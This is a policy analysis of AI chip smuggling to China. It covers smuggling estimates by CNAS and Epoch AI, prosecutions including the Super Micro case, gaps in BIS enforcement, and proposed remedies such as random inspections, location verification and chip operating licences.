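An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips count for more than one and older chips for less. Epoch counts 400 of the older A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, and about 80,000 chips from the Super Micro case, half of them newer B200s, as 141,000. Epoch also covers 2025, when it thinks smuggling grew and shifted towards these newer chips. For 2024 alone, the two estimates are close. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets, as Epoch reports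 them.

| | CNAS paper, June 2025 | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | Not estimated | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | Not estimated | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The agreement on 2024 is weaker confirmation than it looks because the estimates share some assumptions. Epoch AI combined an estimate of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of chips on sale in China. The second uses Grunewald and Fist's range for the number of sellers in 2024 and nearly the same range as theirs for how much those sellers sold.

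The supply-chain estimate is more independent. Epoch added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, using a detection rate that is largely a guess. Epoch's median for that rate is 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

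Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power in the allegations. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting used by Epoch. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not be in China, so Epoch models the number that went there as anywhere from zero to 50,000.

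Trade statistics provide some evidence of smuggling, independent of dealers' accounts and indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Two countries' customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia.

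Epoch's median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of China's AI computing power, compared with 6% and 10% in the CNAS paper. The two papers cover different periods and weigh legal chips differently. Epoch uses theoretical speed, which makes China's $18 billion of H20s equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist adjust for how much of that speed developers can use, so the H20s count for much more. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

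### What prosecutors allege

The largest American case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and sent many of them to China. The indictment gives a value for only some of the diverted servers, at least $510 million worth diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached buyers in China, because the indictment alleges that the Southeast Asian company diverted most of the servers it ordered for the defendants.

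The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges.

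Smaller cases still involve large sums. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The FBI alleges that he sold the technology involved to the Chinese government. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, and this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

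Between President Trump's return to office and mid-November, American prosecutors charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. The cases support the claim that smuggling is large-scale, but they document far fewer than the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents. At the prices Epoch used for the Super Micro case, the $510 million and $300 million shipments together would amount to about 45,000. The rest of the estimate depends on less specific allegations and on assumptions about what investigators have missed.

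### Nvidia's position

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say he saw no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, contrasted his claim of "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" with the indictments and asked whether Nvidia's board was overseeing compliance properly (Warren 2026).

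When House members questioned Huang on 1 December, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A senior House Republican said that Huang had "recanted" his earlier stance (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). But Huang maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). If he is right about Megaspeed, Epoch's list of allegations shrinks by more than a third.

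Fifteen security and AI policy experts have asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. A person familiar with the matter said Nvidia was not a target of any existing national-security investigation, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

### Why enforcement missed the chips

BIS has had very few people in the places where chips change hands. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. One handled investigations, inspections and outreach across Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in May 2024.

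BIS's enforcement budget was about $55 million in 2024. The budget had fallen in real terms over seven years, even though the agency took on broad new controls on Russia and on chips in 2022. Matt Borman, a former senior official, joked that his staff spent 100% of their time on Russia, another 100% on China and 100% on everything else.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals. That estimate is a little shaky, because they also say smuggled chips don't cost much more than legal ones. Both can be true if smugglers buy well below the usual retail price. In one of the deals Epoch AI lists, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million.

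The government has punished more violations since then. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal shipments of chip technology to China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But $252 million of that came from the American company Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment. Penalties go to the federal government as revenue, so they do not automatically pay for more inspectors.

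Chinese law and an agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate once chips reach China. Outside researchers traced American chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the hardware, but anyone collecting similar evidence in China would risk punishment. BIS must therefore catch most shipments in other countries, where inspections can also fail. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection.

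The investigation of Megaspeed shows how slowly a case can move. According to the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. The following month, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. In November 2026 the two departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

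BIS relies mostly on sellers to check their customers, but the law gives them little reason to look hard. A company faces criminal penalties only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without showing that the company knew of a violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards companies for doing the minimum and learning as little as possible about where their chips end up. Nvidia usually sells to server makers, whose products may then pass through several distributors, so it can easily remain unaware of who ends up with the chips. Nvidia has replied that illicit trade is a burden on its business. It also has reason to worry about smuggling, since Washington could respond by restricting sales to more countries.

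Ordinary checks sometimes work. In October 2023 a buyer claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and certified that they were not going to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The seller noticed that the buyer wanted to include someone from a Chinese company in emails about the compliance review, but nobody from the Thai one. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through. Stronger incentives to check would probably stop more orders like this, but they would do less against the scheme alleged at Super Micro, where prosecutors say a co-founder helped deceive his own company's compliance team.

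## Could inspections or features built into the chips stop smuggling?

Fist and Grunewald's first proposal against smuggling, in their 2023 CNAS paper, was fairly low-tech. BIS would keep a registry of who owns each exported AI chip, because at present it has no reliable way of knowing where chips are supposed to be once they leave the seller. Owners would update the registry whenever they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks BIS would pick entries at random and tell the owners to produce those chips at short notice.

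Owners could mail the chips to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back within a day or two. The deadline would be too tight for a smuggler to easily bring a chip back from China. If a chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate its owner and any previous owners.

### How many chips would BIS have to check?

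BIS could miss most smuggled chips and still discover that large-scale smuggling was going on. The number of random inspections it needs is:

inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the total number of exported controlled chips, N is the smallest number of smuggled chips that BIS wants to detect, p is the probability of catching at least one of them, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each randomly inspected chip has a probability of 1 − N/S of being legitimate, so the chance that every inspection misses is 1 − N/S raised to the power of the number of inspections. The formula gives the number of inspections BIS needs to bring that chance down to 1 − p.

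Fist and Grunewald estimate that the stock in 2023 was about 1 million chips. They calculate that BIS would need about 229 inspections for a 90% chance of detecting the smuggling of 10,000 chips, roughly a large cluster for training AI models. To have that chance in every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year.

The calculation assumes that every smuggled chip is on the registry, is as likely to be selected as any other chip, and would fail inspection. The first row below is the researchers' example, and the other rows use their formula with different numbers.

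| Exported chips (S) | Smuggled chips that would fail inspection (N) | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 459 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,301 |
| 10 million | 140,000 | 163 |

If half of 10,000 smuggled chips could pass inspection, as in the second row, BIS would need twice as many checks, which is manageable. Chips missing from the registry are a worse problem because no number of inspections would find them. The proposal might exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips, in which case smugglers could split their orders to qualify.

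The last row uses the pair's later estimate of smuggling in 2024. At that scale, BIS would need very few checks to show that smuggling was widespread, but the indictments have largely shown that already. The registry would now be more useful for producing leads, since it would record the last known owner of every missing chip.

The full programme would cost about $11 million a year, including $9.9 million for staff and $0.8 million for a stock of replacement chips. Each inspection costs only about $200, so ten times as many would add less than $1 million. Data centres would have to replace about one chip in 2,000 each year, far fewer than Fist and Grunewald estimate they already replace because of hardware failures. CNAS researchers formally proposed the registry and random inspections to BIS the following February, in *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024).

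### The 2025 recommendations

By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had concluded that manual checks could not keep up with smuggling. In one reported case, a broker rented temporary space for about 2,400 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, in case Nvidia sent inspectors, and the chips later went to China. Smugglers could also place many small orders and combine the chips into a large cluster in China.

Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations. The first was for chip companies to screen their customers more thoroughly, require their distributors to do the same and report the details to BIS. Nvidia has the most influence here because it can refuse to supply partners that don't comply.

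They also drafted a simpler rule to replace the registry. Anyone transferring more than 100 controlled chips within three months, to or within a foreign country, would have to give BIS the serial numbers and the new owner's details. BIS could impose this rule under its existing powers. But a dealer selling 17 chips a month, the bottom of the range in the pair's smuggling model, would stay below the threshold.

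The third recommendation was location verification. The fourth was for intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks and share their findings with BIS, ideally through a joint team. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agencies were doing this.

The fifth was to pay whistleblowers. A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would create a reward programme modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which gives informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2.2 billion. Grunewald and Fist would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf. Rewards seem well suited to schemes like the one alleged at Super Micro, where colleagues may notice things that inspectors cannot. However, congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip measures to this year's defence bill, and the whistleblower bill is not one of them.

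The pair also urged Congress to give BIS the $313 million the White House requested for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million. They calculated that the increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties for smuggling 2,100 H100s a year.

Location verification has made the clearest progress of the six, both in Congress and at Nvidia.

### How a chip can show where it is

The method works because no signal can travel faster than light. Each chip holds a secret digital key. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the reply took. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of light, is the greatest distance the chip could be from the server.

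Suppose a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the true distance is probably below 1,000 km. Mainland China and the island of Hainan are more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in either. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

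A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be up to 4,500 km away, or it could be nearby on a bad connection. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside. It is also harder to use near the border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip is outside China.

Fist told reporters that the method shows which country a chip is in, according to TechSpot. It does not reveal what the chip is doing. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri cite an estimate that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to develop. They add that the H100 may already have the core functions this version needs.

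Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory verification, also points to working prototypes. These demonstrations show that the method can work when a chip's owner cooperates, but they don't show that it works against smugglers.

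A smuggled chip can stop responding to location checks and still work, so the effect of the checks depends on how missed ones are followed up. Grunewald and Fist suggest that buyers verify their chips within a month of shipment and regularly after that. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars to set up and could disappear after one order. But the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly kept buying servers for two years, and regular checks could have exposed it much sooner.

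### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill would have required location verification for restricted chips within six months. Exporters would then have had to tell BIS if the checks stopped confirming that a chip was outside the countries of concern.

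The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and lets the department choose among several kinds, including the signal-based check and "periodic on-site audits" at the customer's premises.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a company could move evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, because Fist and Grunewald's formula works only if smugglers cannot predict which chips BIS will ask to see. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise audits in its own rules.

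The bill gained support in November 2026 after a scandal involving Nvidia. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects President Trump to sign this one because he wants its military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the text, so the tracking requirement could still change.

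### Chips that need a licence to run

Location verification only reports where a chip is. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed "on-chip governance," security features that can also limit how someone uses the chip.

Many of the parts needed for such features already exist. iPhones contain hardware that stops unauthorised apps from being installed, and Google uses similar technology to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can verify their own firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, and block a return to older versions. They also have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that keeps data private and lets the owner prove certain facts about the chip to someone else.

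Aarne and his co-authors propose adding a hardened security module to every high-end AI chip. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date firmware and a valid operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Without a valid licence, the chip would not run. If BIS learned that a batch of chips had gone to China, the issuer could refuse to renew their licences. The December 2024 paper describes a version in which the licence allows a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or switches off.

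The main technical problem is that companies did not design today's security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who physically has the chip. Aarne and his co-authors estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of work to make the hardware secure enough. In the meantime, they proposed introducing the features in stages:

- Firmware updates would add an early form of operating licence to chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling.
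- Chips would become tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves permanent traces. This would be enough where inspectors can sometimes examine them.
- Later generations would become as close to tamper-proof as possible, so that inspections mattered less.

Operating licences would therefore not replace the 2023 proposal, at least at first. Someone would still have to track who owned each chip and inspect some of the chips.

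*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks that each check for authorisation, so an attacker could not defeat it by breaking a single component. Its authors still think firmware is the quickest way to deploy an off-switch, but more vulnerable to physical attack.

### Objections and replies

A government or large company that has a smuggled chip can put much more effort into breaking its protections than an ordinary thief could. The CNAS researchers argue that security features can still deter smugglers if defeating them is expensive or risks destroying the chip. This argument is more convincing for smugglers who need to modify thousands of chips than for a state laboratory studying a few. A flaw that worked on every chip of the same model would undermine it, so the researchers want prizes for people who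 find such flaws first.

**Privacy and back doors.** Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia and the Chinese government oppose measures like location verification. Foreign buyers have reason to worry about a back door, a hidden way for the manufacturer or the US government to get into a chip. The US National Security Agency once promoted the Clipper chip, whose built-in back door gave officials access to private data. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri call it an example of what to avoid. They argue that a location check needs no access to a customer's data, and they favour designs that let the owner prove specific facts without revealing anything else.

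That answers the privacy worry about location checks fairly well, but is less reassuring about operating licences. The authors say they do not want the government to be able to shut chips down at will, and suggest that several governments and companies might have to agree before a licence is issued. But a Chinese customer would still depend on foreigners to renew it, and Beijing would still object to that dependence even if the technology were perfectly secure.

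Any system that can stop a chip from working creates a new security risk, because an attacker who could block licence renewals might shut down legitimate data centres. Longer licences reduce this risk but give smugglers more time to use stolen chips. A draft of the Chip Security Act avoided the issue by not requiring kill switches and by banning features that could weaken cybersecurity, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The draft also excluded consumer hardware.

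**Lost trust and sales.** Trade groups have called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome", and Transformer notes that foreign governments might avoid American chips if they distrust the tracking. In return for adding secure location verification, the CNAS researchers would have the Commerce Department normally approve sales of those chips to places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and refuse sales of chips without it. This could increase sales if the alternative were a wider ban. If Washington would have allowed the sales anyway, tracking would be an extra cost, and foreign customers would have more reason to buy from other suppliers as Chinese chips improved.

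Chipmakers could use a firmware update to add location checks to many chips they have already sold, but people using smuggled chips in China have little reason to install it. Security blocks built into future chips cannot help with old ones. These measures would therefore miss most of the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already brought into China, although those chips will matter less as better ones replace them.

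### What Nvidia has built

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But independent experts interviewed by Reuters had already agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available.

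Nvidia's own software also supports his argument. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

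This could help against smuggling through fake cloud providers, but does much less against shell companies that buy from resellers. Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring tool, so it is closer to location verification than to an operating licence. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. A system would check the licence before a chip could connect.
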